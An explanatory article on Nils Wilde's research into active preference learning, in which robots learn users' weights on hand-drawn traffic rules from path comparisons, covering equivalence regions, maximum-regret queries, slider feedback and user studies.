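# Nils Wilde on active preference learning to specify robot behavior

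## Nils Wilde and the problem of telling a robot what to do

Nils Wilde is a roboticist and an assistant professor of computer science at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Canada. Much of his research concerns active preference learning, in which a robot learns what a person wants by showing them pairs of possible behaviors and asking which is better. The robot chooses the questions, and each answer narrows down what the person cares about and how much. The method is meant to help people who know how a robot should behave in their building but, as is usually the case, cannot turn that knowledge into the numbers that planning software needs.

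Wilde took a bachelor's and a master's degree at the Technical University of Berlin, then a PhD in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Waterloo in Canada (2016 to 2020), supervised by Dana Kulić and Stephen L. Smith. After another year at Waterloo, Wilde worked from 2021 to 2024 in Javier Alonso-Mora's Autonomous Multi-Robots Lab at TU Delft in the Netherlands before moving to Dalhousie University. Dalhousie's staff page, *Dr. Nils Wilde*, lists preference learning alongside multi-robot coordination and motion planning, and the recent papers range across these topics. In *Cross-Entropy Optimization of Physically Grounded Task and Motion Plans*, Matoses Gimenez, Wilde and colleagues (2025) planned jobs such as carrying a block between two tables by trying many plans at once in a physics simulator, then sampling new ones around the best that worked. One resulting plan lets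 the block slide down a ramp so that the robot doesn't have to drive around it. That method doesn't use human preferences. In *Learning Semantic Priorities for Autonomous Target Search*, by Lodel, Wilde and colleagues (2026), a search-and-rescue robot learns which unexplored areas to visit first from a simulated expert who sometimes overrides its choice.

### Rules without prices

Wilde's running example is a factory or warehouse where driverless vehicles carry material through space they share with pedestrians and human drivers. The vehicles can already get from one place to another without hitting anything, but they lack context, such as which aisles are meant for traffic and where a robot would be a nuisance. So a facility operator draws rules on an on-screen map, marking one-way roads, slow zones and no-go areas. In industry, trained staff do this work. In the PhD thesis *Specifying User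 Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* (2020), Wilde set out to let people without that training do it too.

An operator can easily draw the rules but does not see how much time they add to the robot's trips. A no-go area across a busy passage may add a long detour to every trip. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019) expected that operators who saw the detour would often let the robot break the rule. Presumably this would not apply to safety rules, but a slow zone drawn as a precaution may not be worth three minutes a trip. The robot therefore needs to learn which rules are firm and, for the others, how much time it must save before breaking them becomes acceptable. Asking operators directly is difficult because hardly anyone has a ready answer to a question like "how many seconds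 is this one-way road worth to you?"

Wilde's answer starts by describing every path through a few features, meaning measurable properties. One feature is the path's duration. Each rule adds another, which counts the stretches of the map where the path breaks that rule. A weight says how much a feature matters to the user, and the cost function adds everything up:

cost of a path = time + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

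Here φ₁ is the number of stretches on which the path breaks rule 1, and w₁ is that rule's weight. Wilde measures the weights in units of time, so a weight is the longest delay the user would accept to keep the robot from breaking the rule on one stretch. The robot has the map and the features but not the weights. Wilde assumes that the user judges paths by this cost and wants it as low as possible.

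Wilde, Smith and Kulić (2020) describe the weighted sum as the usual model in the field. It reduces learning what someone wants to learning a list of numbers. In most such systems a designer picks the features in advance, but here the user creates them by drawing on the map. Two operators in the same building can therefore end up with different features as well as different weights.

### From an answer to an inequality

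A made-up example with a single rule shows what the robot can learn from one answer. A robot has to cross a building, and the operator would prefer it to avoid a certain corridor. Each route's score is its minutes plus w times the meters the robot drives in the corridor, and lower scores are better. The operator's true w is 1.2, but the operator couldn't have stated that number and the robot has no access to it.

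| Route | Minutes | Meters in the corridor | Cost if w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Q | 6 | 4 | 10.8 |
| R | 7.5 | 1.8 | 9.66 |

R is the best route for this operator. The robot begins with a query, which asks the operator to choose between two paths, P and Q. The operator prefers P, which has a cost of 10, to Q, which has a cost of 10.8. The robot sees only the choice, but that choice implies that 10 is at most 6 + 4w, so w must be at least 1. The robot can then rule out Q permanently, because R has a lower cost than Q for every such w. It cannot yet decide between P and R.

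Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2018), in *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning Through Interaction*, turned this step into an algorithm. The algorithm starts from a path that obeys every rule, which in the example is P. The duration of that path also caps the weights. At 10 minutes per meter, P already beats both routes through the corridor, so the robot doesn't need to consider higher weights. The feasible set (all weights consistent with the answers so far) therefore runs from 0 to 10 at the start and from 1 to 10 after the first answer.

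With several rules the weights form a list, and each answer constrains the list as a whole. If the user prefers path i to path j, then

(φⁱ − φʲ) · w ≤ tʲ − tⁱ

where t is a path's duration and φ its list of rule violations. Geometrically this is a flat cut through the space of possible weights, with the true ones on a known side of it. What remains after all the cuts is a polyhedron, and it only ever shrinks.

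An example in the thesis with two no-go areas shows how little the robot may need to learn. Driving through both areas takes 4 units of time, driving through only the first takes 6, and going around both takes 8. The user prefers the 4-unit path to the 8-unit path, so the weights of the two areas add up to at most 4. The user then prefers the 6-unit path to the 4-unit path, so the second weight is at least 2. The first weight is therefore at most 2, so the 6-unit path's time plus weight is at most 8, and the path is optimal for all weights consistent with the user's choices. The robot has found the best path without learning the exact value of either weight. Wilde calls a set of weights that all make the same path optimal an equivalence region, and much of the later work builds on that idea.

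For each question in the 2018 method, the robot shows the path the user has liked best so far next to a new one, which must be optimal for some weights that are still feasible. The heuristic that did better in the paper's tests takes the smallest feasible weights, in effect proposing a fast path that the user has not yet ruled out. In the corridor example it would start with the query above, since Q is the best route if w is 0. The robot never has to wait for the user, because it can drive the current favorite whether or not the user answers more questions.

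Wilde and colleagues proved that this procedure finds the user's best path given enough answers. The process must end because a map has finitely many paths and every clear preference eliminates at least one equivalence region. In the worst case, however, it requires as many questions as there are paths between start and goal. That number can grow exponentially with the size of the map, beyond what any operator would be willing to answer.

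The method did much better in simulation. Wilde tested it on layouts of real industrial facilities with simulated users, programs that answer queries from known weights. Users with 4, 10 and 20 rules all needed about five to eight questions. The user with 20 rules, most of them mild, gained the most, as the best path beat the one that followed every rule by over 80%. The user with 4 strict rules gained little, because the path that followed every rule was usually already the best. The method is therefore most useful for people who draw many rules they do not feel strongly about, as a cautious beginner probably would.

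But these simulated users never made a mistake, and the 2018 method depends on that. If the operator in the corridor example had picked Q by mistake, the robot would have concluded that w is at most 1. This would have ruled out the true value of 1.2, and no later answer could have restored it. In the thesis, Wilde names this as a weakness, since real people at least occasionally contradict themselves. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019) replaced the hard cuts with probabilities, so that an odd answer makes some weights less likely without ruling them out. Later work introduced queries based on maximum regret, which target the worst possible mistake.

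### Showing, choosing and scoring

Wilde's work belongs to reward learning, the study of how a machine can infer what someone wants from that person's behavior or feedback. (A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed.) The older approach is learning from demonstrations. In its best-known form, inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs the task and the machine searches for a reward function that the performance would maximize. This function is often the same weighted sum, so the older approach differs from Wilde's more in the evidence it uses than in its mathematics.

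A demonstration of one complete route carries information about every turn the person did not take, while a choice between two paths yields a single inequality. But demonstrations can require expertise, a system may need a great many of them, and they are nearly impossible for some machines, such as a swarm, whose movements one person can hardly demonstrate. The facility operator would also have to draw whole routes without knowing how long the alternatives take, when the original problem was not knowing how much time the rules add. A query shows the operator the durations and broken rules of both paths, and the operator only has to choose between them.

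That advantage disappears when both paths are bad and the user has to keep choosing the less bad one. In *Learning User Preferences from Corrections on State Lattices*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) tried a compromise in which the user corrects the path the robot proposes. Each answer takes more effort, but the user no longer has to draw rules beforehand. In the thesis, Wilde sketches a combined system where people could choose, correct or redraw as they like. That seems right, since a designer doesn't have to rely on only one kind of evidence.

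Comparisons also play a large part in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, just as the operator cannot put a number on a one-way road. Wilde and colleagues cite 2017 work by Paul Christiano and others, who asked people which of two stretches of behavior they preferred and trained an agent on the replies. Developers of language models adopted the same idea. People compare pairs of answers, a neural network called a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and further training pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers. Scores and choices are usually linked by the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone picks A over B rises smoothly with the difference in score. Lodel and colleagues use the same formula for their search-and-rescue expert, but they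 keep a minimum probability of a wrong choice, however large the difference.

A reward model differs from Wilde's robot in its features. The robot has a short list of weights, each attached to something that a person drew on a map. If it had learned that a meter of corridor is worth twelve minutes, anyone could read that off and object. A reward model's network forms its own features from the text, and these may include things nobody meant to reward, such as length or a confident tone. There is also no procedure that finds the highest-scoring of all possible answers, as there is for the best path on a map, and whatever answers training does find may score well because the reward model is wrong about them. The question of which comparisons are worth a person's time applies to both systems, but a proof about Wilde's robot does not carry over to a system that uses a reward model.

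### What keeps the problem small

Several assumptions make the robot's task manageable, and each can be wrong. The first is that the features are known. If the operator also cares about noise outside the meeting rooms but never drew a zone there, no choice of weights can represent that preference, and the robot will treat answers based on it as evidence about corridors.

The linear cost treats the fourth meter of corridor as exactly as bad as the first, so it can't represent an operator who minds a long intrusion much more than a short one. It can also rule out reasonable compromises. If the example included a route S with 9 minutes and 1 meter of corridor, some people would surely choose it, since it is faster than P and stays out of the corridor more than R does. But S beats P only if w is below 1, and it beats R only if w is above 1.875, so no value of w makes S the best route and the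 robot will never propose it. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora took up this defect in 2024. In an abstract on TU Delft's *N. Wilde* page, they note that a weighted sum can miss relevant trade-offs even in simple planning problems, and they propose a weighted maximum of the objectives instead.

The method also assumes one user. If a colleague with a w of 0.8 answers the first query too, they prefer Q, at 9.2 against 10, which implies that w is at most 1. The operator's answer implied that w is at least 1, so only w = 1 fits both answers, and that is neither person's value. The same thing happens if one person changes their mind between queries, which violates the method's assumption of stable preferences.

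Finally, the robot needs a planner that always finds the lowest-cost path for any given weights. Otherwise, it could take the wrong corridor even after learning the operator's weights perfectly. This is a solved problem on a map made of discrete points and connections, and Wilde mostly uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. When the planner is reliable, a bad route points to wrong weights or an incomplete cost function.

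## How the next question is chosen, in proofs and with simulated users

An operator will answer only a limited number of questions, so it matters a lot which pairs of paths the robot shows. Active learning methods usually score every candidate pair by how much the robot can expect to learn from the answer, then show the pair with the highest score. The main competing methods score a pair by what the answer reveals about the weights, while Wilde scores it by what the answer reveals about which path to take.

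### Finding the region instead of the weight

In the corridor example, Q is the best route when w is below about 0.68, R is best between about 0.68 and 1.39, and P is best above about 1.39. These three ranges of w are the equivalence regions, and the robot only has to find the right one.

The algorithm in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* gives each region a probability. It assumes that the user's answers fit their true cost function with some probability p, the user's accuracy, which must be above 1/2. After each answer, the robot multiplies a region's probability by p if all weights in the region agree with the answer, by 1 − p if all of them disagree, and by 1/2 if some agree and some don't. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With p = 0.9 and equal probabilities at the start, the example goes like this:

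| | Q is best (w below 0.68) | R is best (0.68 to 1.39) | P is best (above 1.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Operator prefers P to Q | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Operator prefers R to P | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

The first answer implies that w is at least 1. That value is in the middle of R's region, so the answer moves probability from Q to P and leaves R's probability unchanged. The second answer makes R the most probable. Even if the operator had picked Q by mistake in the first query, two correct answers (R over Q, then R over P) would bring R's probability to 0.82.

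As in 2018, one of the two paths is always the user's current favorite. The robot chooses the other greedily. It looks one question ahead and picks the path whose comparison with the favorite should remove the most probability before rescaling.

Wilde proved that the probability of the right region tends to 1 as the answers accumulate. The core of the proof is a majority vote. Suppose there are only two paths and the user has picked the better one k times out of n. The robot's belief in the right region is then

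1 / (1 + (p̂ / (1 − p̂))ⁿ⁻²ᵏ)

where p̂ is the robot's estimate of the user's accuracy. A user who is right more often than not will in the long run pick the better path more than n/2 times. The exponent then becomes ever more negative and the belief approaches 1. The estimate p̂ can be wrong as long as it is above 1/2. With more paths, the robot needs an endless supply of answers that count against each rival of the best path, and Wilde showed that the greedy rule eventually provides them.

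The theorem puts no bound on how long this takes. It also assumes that each repetition of a question provides new evidence, but a person who sees the same two paths again will probably repeat the earlier answer. Nor does it cover someone who consistently misjudges one pair, because their accuracy for that pair is below 1/2.

The robot also can't list all the regions on a realistic map. If every stretch of the map has its own rule, any path can be the best one, because the weights on its own stretches may be zero and all the others high. There are then as many regions as paths, and counting the paths between two points is #P-hard, so no fast method is known and finding one would imply P = NP. In the thesis, Wilde showed that even describing a single region can be this hard. The robot therefore samples weights, plans the best path for each and works only with the regions it finds this way.

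### The test against volume removal

The 2019 simulations used volume removal, which Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017, as the comparison method. It picks the query expected to eliminate the largest share of the weight space, again weighted by probability. But regions differ greatly in size. In the corridor example, w ranges from 0 to 10, and P is the best route for 86% of that range. Halving P's region would count as great progress under volume removal, although the robot would take P in either half.

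For the simulations, Wilde recruited people to draw rules on the layout of a real industrial facility, which produced three sets of 26, 41 and 52 constraints. Simulated users with randomly selected weights then answered up to 30 queries per trial. The equivalence region method eventually gave the true region a probability above one half in 70% of 180 trials, compared with 40% for volume removal. The simulated users made mistakes according to the volume removal method's model of human error, so the choice of user should not have favored Wilde's method.

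When the simulated users gave a wrong answer 20% of the time, the figures fell to 42% and 20%. Wilde's method still did about twice as well, but it failed in most trials, and 30 questions is already a lot to ask of a facility operator. Misjudging the user's accuracy did little harm, at least when the error was only 0.1. Most trials either succeeded quickly or made almost no progress, and in the hard cases the robot took a long time to first show the best path.

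Equivalence regions also have weaknesses. Two regions count as different even if their best paths differ by one second, so the robot may ask about a distinction the user would barely notice. In some problems, each answer affects only a few regions. If a robot can move freely instead of along a fixed network, the regions may become so small that each holds a single weight, making the method the same as volume removal.

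### Asking about the worst mistake

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, therefore took into account how bad it would be to confuse two paths. Let P be the best path for weights w_P and Q the best path for weights w_Q. If the robot settles on P but the user's weights are really w_Q, the regret is

r(w_P, w_Q) = c(P, w_Q) / c*(w_Q)

The numerator is the cost of P to a user with weights w_Q, and the denominator is the lowest cost of any path for that user. A regret of 1 means that P is optimal for that user, and 1.25 means that its cost is 25% above the minimum.

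The robot doesn't know which of the two mistakes it might make, so it adds the regrets in both directions, r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P). It then multiplies the sum by the probabilities of w_P and w_Q given the answers so far. Without that discount it might keep asking about a terrible mistake that the user's answers have already made very unlikely. The whole algorithm has five steps:

1. Sample a set of weights at random and plan the best path for each.
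2. For every pair of sampled weights, compute the sum of the two regrets and multiply it by both probabilities.
3. Show the user the two paths with the highest score.
4. Multiply the probability of each sampled weight by p if it agrees with the answer and by 1 − p if it doesn't.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the questions run out, then average the weights by probability and return the best path for that average.

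Suppose the robot in the corridor example has sampled the values 0.5, 1 and 2 for w. The best routes for these are Q, R and P, respectively. All three values are equally likely at first, so only the regrets matter.

| Pair | Regret of taking the first when the second is best | Regret of taking the second when the first is best | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 10 / 8 = 1.25 | 14 / 10 = 1.40 | 2.65 |
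| P and R | 10 / 9.3 = 1.08 | 11.1 / 10 = 1.11 | 2.19 |
| R and Q | 8.4 / 8 = 1.05 | 10 / 9.3 = 1.08 | 2.13 |

The robot first shows P and Q. The operator prefers P, so w is at least 1 and the sample 0.5 drops out (or becomes unlikely, if the robot allows for mistakes). The robot then shows P and R. The operator prefers R, at 9.66 against 10 for P, so w is at most about 1.39. The exact value of w is still unknown, but R is the best route for the whole remaining range, so the robot can stop asking.

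The robot samples because the exact calculation is too hard. Wilde showed in the thesis that finding the maximum regret on a map of discrete points and connections is NP-complete. The method also has no guarantee of learning efficiently. Lowering the average regret instead of the maximum would give that guarantee, but the average can be low while one terrible path is still a candidate, and Wilde wanted queries that eliminate such paths.

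### The test against information gain

By 2020 the strongest rival was a method that Erdem Bıyık and colleagues had published the year before. It chooses the query with the highest information gain,

I(w; answer) = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula takes the robot's present uncertainty about the weights and subtracts the uncertainty it expects to have after the answer. In the corridor example, a further query that narrowed w from between 1 and 1.39 to between 1.1 and 1.3 would have a positive score, although R is the best route either way.

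Wilde and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, with 10 queries per trial and 200 repetitions. In the first task, taken from Bıyık's own work, a car drives on a three-lane road near another vehicle, and four features describe its behavior. The second adds features such as acceleration and minimum speed. In the third, a mobile robot crosses a building with 18 marked areas, and there are 19 weights, one for each area and one for travel time. The simulated users made more mistakes when two paths were similar in cost, but the maximum regret method assumed a constant accuracy of 0.85, so its model of the user was wrong.

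The comparison measured error in two ways. Weight error is ½(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the learned and the true list of weights. Path error is the regret of the final path under the user's true weights, minus 1. An estimate with a smaller weight error can have a larger path error. If the robot in the corridor example learned a w of 1.5, it would be off by 0.3 and take P, which is 3.5% worse than R for the operator. If it learned 0.7, it would be off by 0.5 but take R, with no path error.

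On the simple driving task, information gain learned the weights better than maximum regret, but the two methods had about the same path error. On the larger driving task, information gain did better at first but made little progress after the sixth query. Its median path error was still about 0.05 at the end, while maximum regret's was close to 0 by the eighth query. On the navigation task, both methods learned the weights equally poorly, but maximum regret found the best path in nearly all trials after five queries, while information gain still had an average path error of about 0.15 after eight.

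The maximum regret queries were also easier for the simulated users to answer. On the simple driving task, their average chance of answering correctly was 0.94, against 0.84 for information gain, even though Bıyık's information gain method was designed to ask easy questions. On the larger driving task it was 0.96 against 0.92, and on the navigation task it was 0.99 for both. A pair with high regret is usually easier to judge because its two options differ a lot in cost. But the regrets come from the sampled weights, so the difference may be small for a particular user. In the corridor example, P and Q have the highest regret, but they cost this operator 10 and 10.8, which makes them harder to choose between than R and Q.

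Maximum regret was also faster, taking about 0.3 seconds per query compared with 6 for information gain. It doesn't require computing how each possible answer would change the robot's beliefs. But in the driving tasks, it also searched only 40,000 pairs of paths, while information gain searched 500,000, which may account for part of the gap.

### Is path error the right test?

An obvious objection is that Wilde's method wins on a measure close to the one it optimizes. Wilde replies that users judge what the robot does and never see its weights. This is partly convincing, because an operator has no reason to care whether w is 1.2 or 1.3 if the robot takes the same route. The win also wasn't guaranteed, since the method has no access to the true weights used to calculate path error and didn't win on the simple driving task.

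To test whether path error or weight error better predicts how a robot will perform in new situations, Wilde and colleagues generated 40 simulated users with 200 estimates of each user's weights, then moved the other car to create five new driving situations. Path error in the original situation had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new ones, while weight error had a correlation of only 0.28. On the larger driving task, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

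Neither measure predicted anything on the navigation task. Speed and distance to other cars matter on every road, but a no-go area matters only to trips that might pass through it. This is awkward for Wilde because the navigation task is the one that resembles the facility operator's problem. Suppose another trip requires the robot to drive 6.5 minutes longer to avoid 5 meters of the corridor. It should take the detour only if w is above 1.3, but a robot that stopped asking once w lay between 1 and 1.39 can't determine whether it is. The method asks fewer questions by ignoring whatever doesn't affect the current trip, so the operator may have to answer some of the skipped questions later.

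Wilde later worked with Bıyık and Sadigh, whose methods had been compared with his in these tests. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), they and Stephen Smith write that the main limitation of judging by behavior is that the results depend on the particular scenarios. In that paper's simulations, information gain learned the weights better than maximum regret, and the two methods did equally well on behavior. The advantage of maximum regret therefore seems to depend on the task.

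A more practical problem is that maximum regret requires the best path for every sampled weight, whereas information gain can compare random paths. For the driving tasks, no planner could guarantee the best path, so Wilde used a general-purpose optimizer and checked its results against a stored collection of paths. In the thesis, Wilde calls this sampling in advance "a major hindrance" and suggests adding a few new paths after each question instead.

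Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, accept Wilde's criticism of information gain but raise the same practical objection. In their method, which Bıyık helped develop, the designer first chooses a measure of how similar two reward functions are, for example whether they rank paths in the same order. The robot then picks the query that should make the reward functions that remain plausible most similar by that measure. The robot doesn't need to find optimal paths to do this. The designer can also measure similarity in the situations where the robot will eventually work, which might help with the trouble Wilde had on the navigation task.

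With simulated users, this method beat information gain on artificial data, on a robot arm that feeds a patient, and on judging the writing quality of Reddit comments. In each case, the robot or program was tested in a different setting from the one it learned in. These results support Wilde's point that learning the weights is the wrong goal, but Ellis and colleagues did not test maximum regret. On the Reddit task, the version designed to predict users' choices also ranked comments better than the version designed to rank them, so a method may not always do best on the measure it aims at. In the thesis, Wilde credits information gain with a proof of efficiency, but Ellis and colleagues, citing later work by Bıyık, write that none is known. Such a proof would concern uncertainty about the weights and guarantee little about the path.

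*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives further reason to aim queries at decisions. It analyzes a case with d separate comparisons, all clear except one near-tie with a gap of ε. A method that only reduces uncertainty about the parameters needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while one that also considers how close each comparison is to a tie needs about d + 1/ε². For 20 comparisons and a gap of 0.1, that is roughly 2,000 answers against 120, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. However, the better method asks mostly about the near-tie. Choosing queries by maximum regret would tend to avoid that comparison, because confusing two almost equally good paths leaves the user only slightly worse off.

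An algorithm can also choose questions for their information gain about a decision. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare pairs of medical outcomes. The algorithm picks the comparison that should reveal the most about the share of patients for whom treatment is preferable, because that share alone determines the best policy.

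In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) still choose queries by information gain about the weights, but they change the robot's beliefs before the first query. The robot learns from demonstrations, identifies which features the person taught badly, and discards what it had inferred about them. Most of its uncertainty is then about those features, so information gain selects queries about them. In simulation, this improved on standard information gain by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, and it also helped in a study with 12 people. Like Wilde, Merker and colleagues judge the result by behavior, using the true reward of the paths that the learned weights rank highest.

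## What studies with people found

Researchers can check what a robot learns from a simulated user against the true weights a programmer set. A person may not have true weights, and nobody can look them up if they do. Wilde still asked people the robot's questions in two projects. In the first, participants revised traffic rules they had drawn themselves, and in the second, they answered on a slider.

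### Revising hand-drawn rules

Wilde and colleagues recruited 31 people for the traffic rules study, for about an hour each. Participants each drew between 10 and 38 rules, such as roads and slow zones, on a map adapted from a real industrial facility, with loading docks, storage, an assembly line and busy pedestrian areas. A road penalizes the robot for driving the wrong way and rewards it for driving the right way. The reward is a negative weight, and the researchers limited its size so that the robot could never gain by driving in circles.

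The 2018 method learns about a single trip, but a warehouse robot makes many, so the new algorithm also has to choose which trip to query the user about. Before each query, it samples five trips at random and looks for an alternative to the user's current favorite path on each. It then selects the trip whose alternative would save the most time. All answers constrain the same weights, so an answer about one trip can change the robot's route on another.

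Many different weights may still be feasible after 20 queries, the limit in this study. The robot then uses the feasible weights with the largest sum, which keeps the rules about as strict as the answers allow. In the corridor example, w could be anything from 1 to 10 after the first answer. The robot would set w to 10 and stay out of the corridor until further answers lowered the upper bound.

Of the 31 participants, 30 accepted at least one alternative to the path that followed their rules. Participants chose the alternative in 44% of queries and rejected the original path at some point on 62% of the trips they saw. Before the queries, the robot's trips took on average 1.81 times as long as they would have without rules. Afterwards, they took 1.55 times as long. This drop of about 14% removed roughly a third of the delay the rules had caused.

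The rules also varied less in their effect, with the standard deviation of this ratio falling from 0.43 to 0.22. People whose rules had added the most time gained the most, and the 21 novices gained more than the 10 participants who had used the system once before. However, the robot became slightly less predictable, because relaxed rules give it more routes to choose from. Participants gave the system a mean usability score of 69 out of 100, pulled down by two very low scores. The median was 75, the same as the average an earlier review found for graphical interfaces.

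### How much of the gain was built in

The study had no comparison group. Participants might have saved just as much time if the researchers had simply told them how long each trip took and let them redraw their rules. Almost half wanted to change their rules during the queries, which the system did not allow. Wilde and colleagues took this as a sign that people struggle to picture how their rules will affect the robot, and suggested showing its behavior while people draw the rules. In the thesis, Wilde also suggests letting people edit the rules later.

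The design also favored faster trips, because penalties start at full strength, answers can only lower them, and the algorithm looks for the alternative that saves the most time. Someone who answered at random would probably have ended up with faster trips too. Wilde and colleagues point out that faster trips weren't guaranteed, since a user may accept a slower path because it follows a road, but that would be an exception. Some of the savings may also have come from trips that the participant never saw.

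Time is also an odd measure of success for rules meant to make the robot put other things ahead of speed. The acceptance rates are better evidence, because participants could see which rules an alternative would break and often chose it anyway. However, the building was simulated, so their choices affected no real pedestrians. The participants were also not the intended users, as 24 of the 31 belonged to Waterloo's engineering faculty. The researchers were building a web version to reach people who work in industrial facilities. OTTO Motors, a maker of warehouse robots, paid for part of the research.

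Four participants gave answers that no set of weights could explain. Suppose the operator in the corridor example refuses to let the robot drive 4 meters through the corridor to save 4 minutes, so w is at least 1. On another trip, the operator allows 5 meters to save the same 4 minutes, so w is at most 0.8. The operator may have a good reason, such as someone waiting at the end of the second trip, but the feasible set is empty. As Wilde and colleagues note, people can also depart from the model without contradicting themselves this openly, so at least four participants departed from it.

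Wilde and colleagues reply that the simple model learns fast. Within 20 queries, it found alternatives that people accepted, while a model that allows for mistakes would usually need more. They had tested their own model of that kind, from 2019, only in simulation. That model would not have solved another problem that participants described. Some rejected a path because it broke both an important rule and a minor one, although they would have accepted breaking the minor one alone. From that answer, the robot learns only that the two rules combined are worth more than the time saved. Wilde and colleagues suggest also asking people which feature decided their choice, though this would make the interaction more complicated.

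### From a choice to a slider

Another way to get more from each question is to ask how strongly the user prefers one path. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık, Sadigh and Smith replaced the choice with a slider. The middle means no preference, and each end means a strong preference for one of the two paths. A user who makes no mistakes sets the slider to

ψ = (r(P) − r(Q)) / (α · δ)

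Here r is the reward of a path, δ is the largest difference in reward between any two available paths, and α is the user's saturation point, a number between 0 and 1. Once the difference in reward between P and Q reaches α · δ, the user pushes the slider all the way to one end (ψ = 1 or −1), so the robot gets the same feedback for any larger difference.

In the corridor example, P has a cost of 10 for the operator, Q has a cost of 10.8 and R has a cost of 9.66, so δ is 1.14. If α is 1, the operator moves the slider 0.8 / 1.14, or 0.70, toward P when comparing P and Q, and 0.30 toward R when comparing P and R. An operator with the same preferences but an α of 0.5 would move it all the way to P in the first query and 0.60 toward R in the second.

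The same two answers given as choices told the robot only that w lies between 1 and 1.39. With the slider, each inequality becomes an equation:

4w − 4 = 0.70β

2.5 − 1.8w = 0.30β

The left sides are the amounts by which P beats Q and R beats P. The two equations determine both unknowns, w and β (which stands for α · δ), and give w = 1.2. With more weights, a choice limits the possible weights to one side of a flat boundary, while a slider answer limits them to the boundary itself. A slider at the very end still gives an inequality, but it is stricter than the one from a choice because the difference must be at least β instead of at least zero.

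Any weights that fit a user's slider answers therefore also fit the choices the same user would have made. Wilde and colleagues used this to prove that, for the same queries and a user who makes no mistakes, the worst estimate the robot could still make is never worse with the slider than with choices. The proof covers both weight similarity and the reward of the resulting path, but it does not show how large the advantage is.

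People place sliders imprecisely, so the full model adds normally distributed noise and rounds the result to the nearest notch. Notches 0.1 apart give 21 positions. Notches 1 apart leave only "A", "B" and "about equal", which is a soft choice. The researchers could therefore compare sliders and soft choices under the same model of human error.

They did this first in a driving simulation with ten features and 284 simulated users. Relative reward is the reward of the robot's final path divided by that of the best path, both judged by the user's true weights. After 20 queries, the averages were:

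| How the robot picks queries | Weight similarity, soft choice | Weight similarity, slider | Relative reward, soft choice | Relative reward, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures, such as 0.79 and 0.90 for weight similarity with information gain, but the pattern is the same. It also reports that after only five slider answers, relative reward was 0.96 with maximum regret and 0.92 with information gain. Maximum regret might therefore suit an operator who has little patience for questions, even though the two methods perform about equally by the end. When the researchers tripled the noise, every method did worse, but sliders still did better on both measures.

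### The robot that serves drinks

Participants taught a robot arm to bring a customer a drink by comparing videos of two movements. Their preferences could concern five things: which drink the robot served, how high it moved, how fast it moved, which way a pan on the stove pointed, and whether the drink passed over the pan or behind it. Participants wrote down their preferences on each beforehand, which the researchers hoped would make their answers more consistent. This may also have made them more consistent than an operator who has never thought about these preferences.

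Each participant answered ten queries per method, then watched the movement the robot considered best and rated it from 1 to 5. The first study, with 18 people, compared soft choices and sliders on random queries, and also tested sliders on queries selected by information gain. The second, with 14 people, compared the two on queries selected by information gain.

The true weights were unknown, so the researchers measured how well the robot predicted ten further answers. They used log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the robot's model gave to those answers, so numbers closer to zero are better. With information gain, the average was −28.8 after slider answers and −46.0 after soft choices. With random queries, it was −36.2 after slider answers and −51.2 after soft choices. All these differences were significant (p < .001).

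If these are natural logarithms, a robot that considered all 21 slider positions equally likely would score about −30. Even the best models were therefore barely better than guessing the exact position at random, and much of the sliders' lead came from how badly the models trained on soft choices did. Noise caused a large part of the difficulty. In a pilot with three people, a noise level of 0.35 on a slider only 2 units long fitted the answers best, compared with 0.1 in the main simulations. Wilde and colleagues concede that such a high value suggests their model of the user may be wrong.

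The ten test answers were all slider answers, which could have favored training on sliders. To check this, the researchers reanalyzed the first study with a test set of three slider answers and three soft choices. Sliders still did better (p < .05). This weakens the objection but does not remove it, since half of the test answers still came from sliders and the soft choices used for training came only from random queries.

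Participants did not notice any benefit in the robot's behavior. With random queries, they rated the result of soft choices slightly higher (3.9 against 3.6), and with information gain they rated the result of sliders slightly higher (4.5 against 4.2), but neither difference was significant. They found soft choices easier (4.5 and 4.6, compared with 3.8 and 3.6 for sliders) and did not find sliders more expressive.

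Wilde and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy, because ten queries of either kind were enough to find a movement people liked. They also argue that predicting answers is valuable in itself, because it requires the robot to compare mediocre movements as well as find the best one. Both points are reasonable, but the second is hard to reconcile with Wilde's earlier argument for judging a robot by what it does. By that standard, the studies show no advantage for sliders over soft choices.

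The comparison also fixed the number of questions, although a slider question may take longer to answer. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) avoided this problem by having experts give feedback for 21 minutes with each interface. *CRED* (2026) dealt with the unknown weights by giving its 25 participants instructions that defined the right reward function, so the researchers could measure how close the robot came to it. But people who follow instructions may answer more consistently than people who answer from their own preferences.

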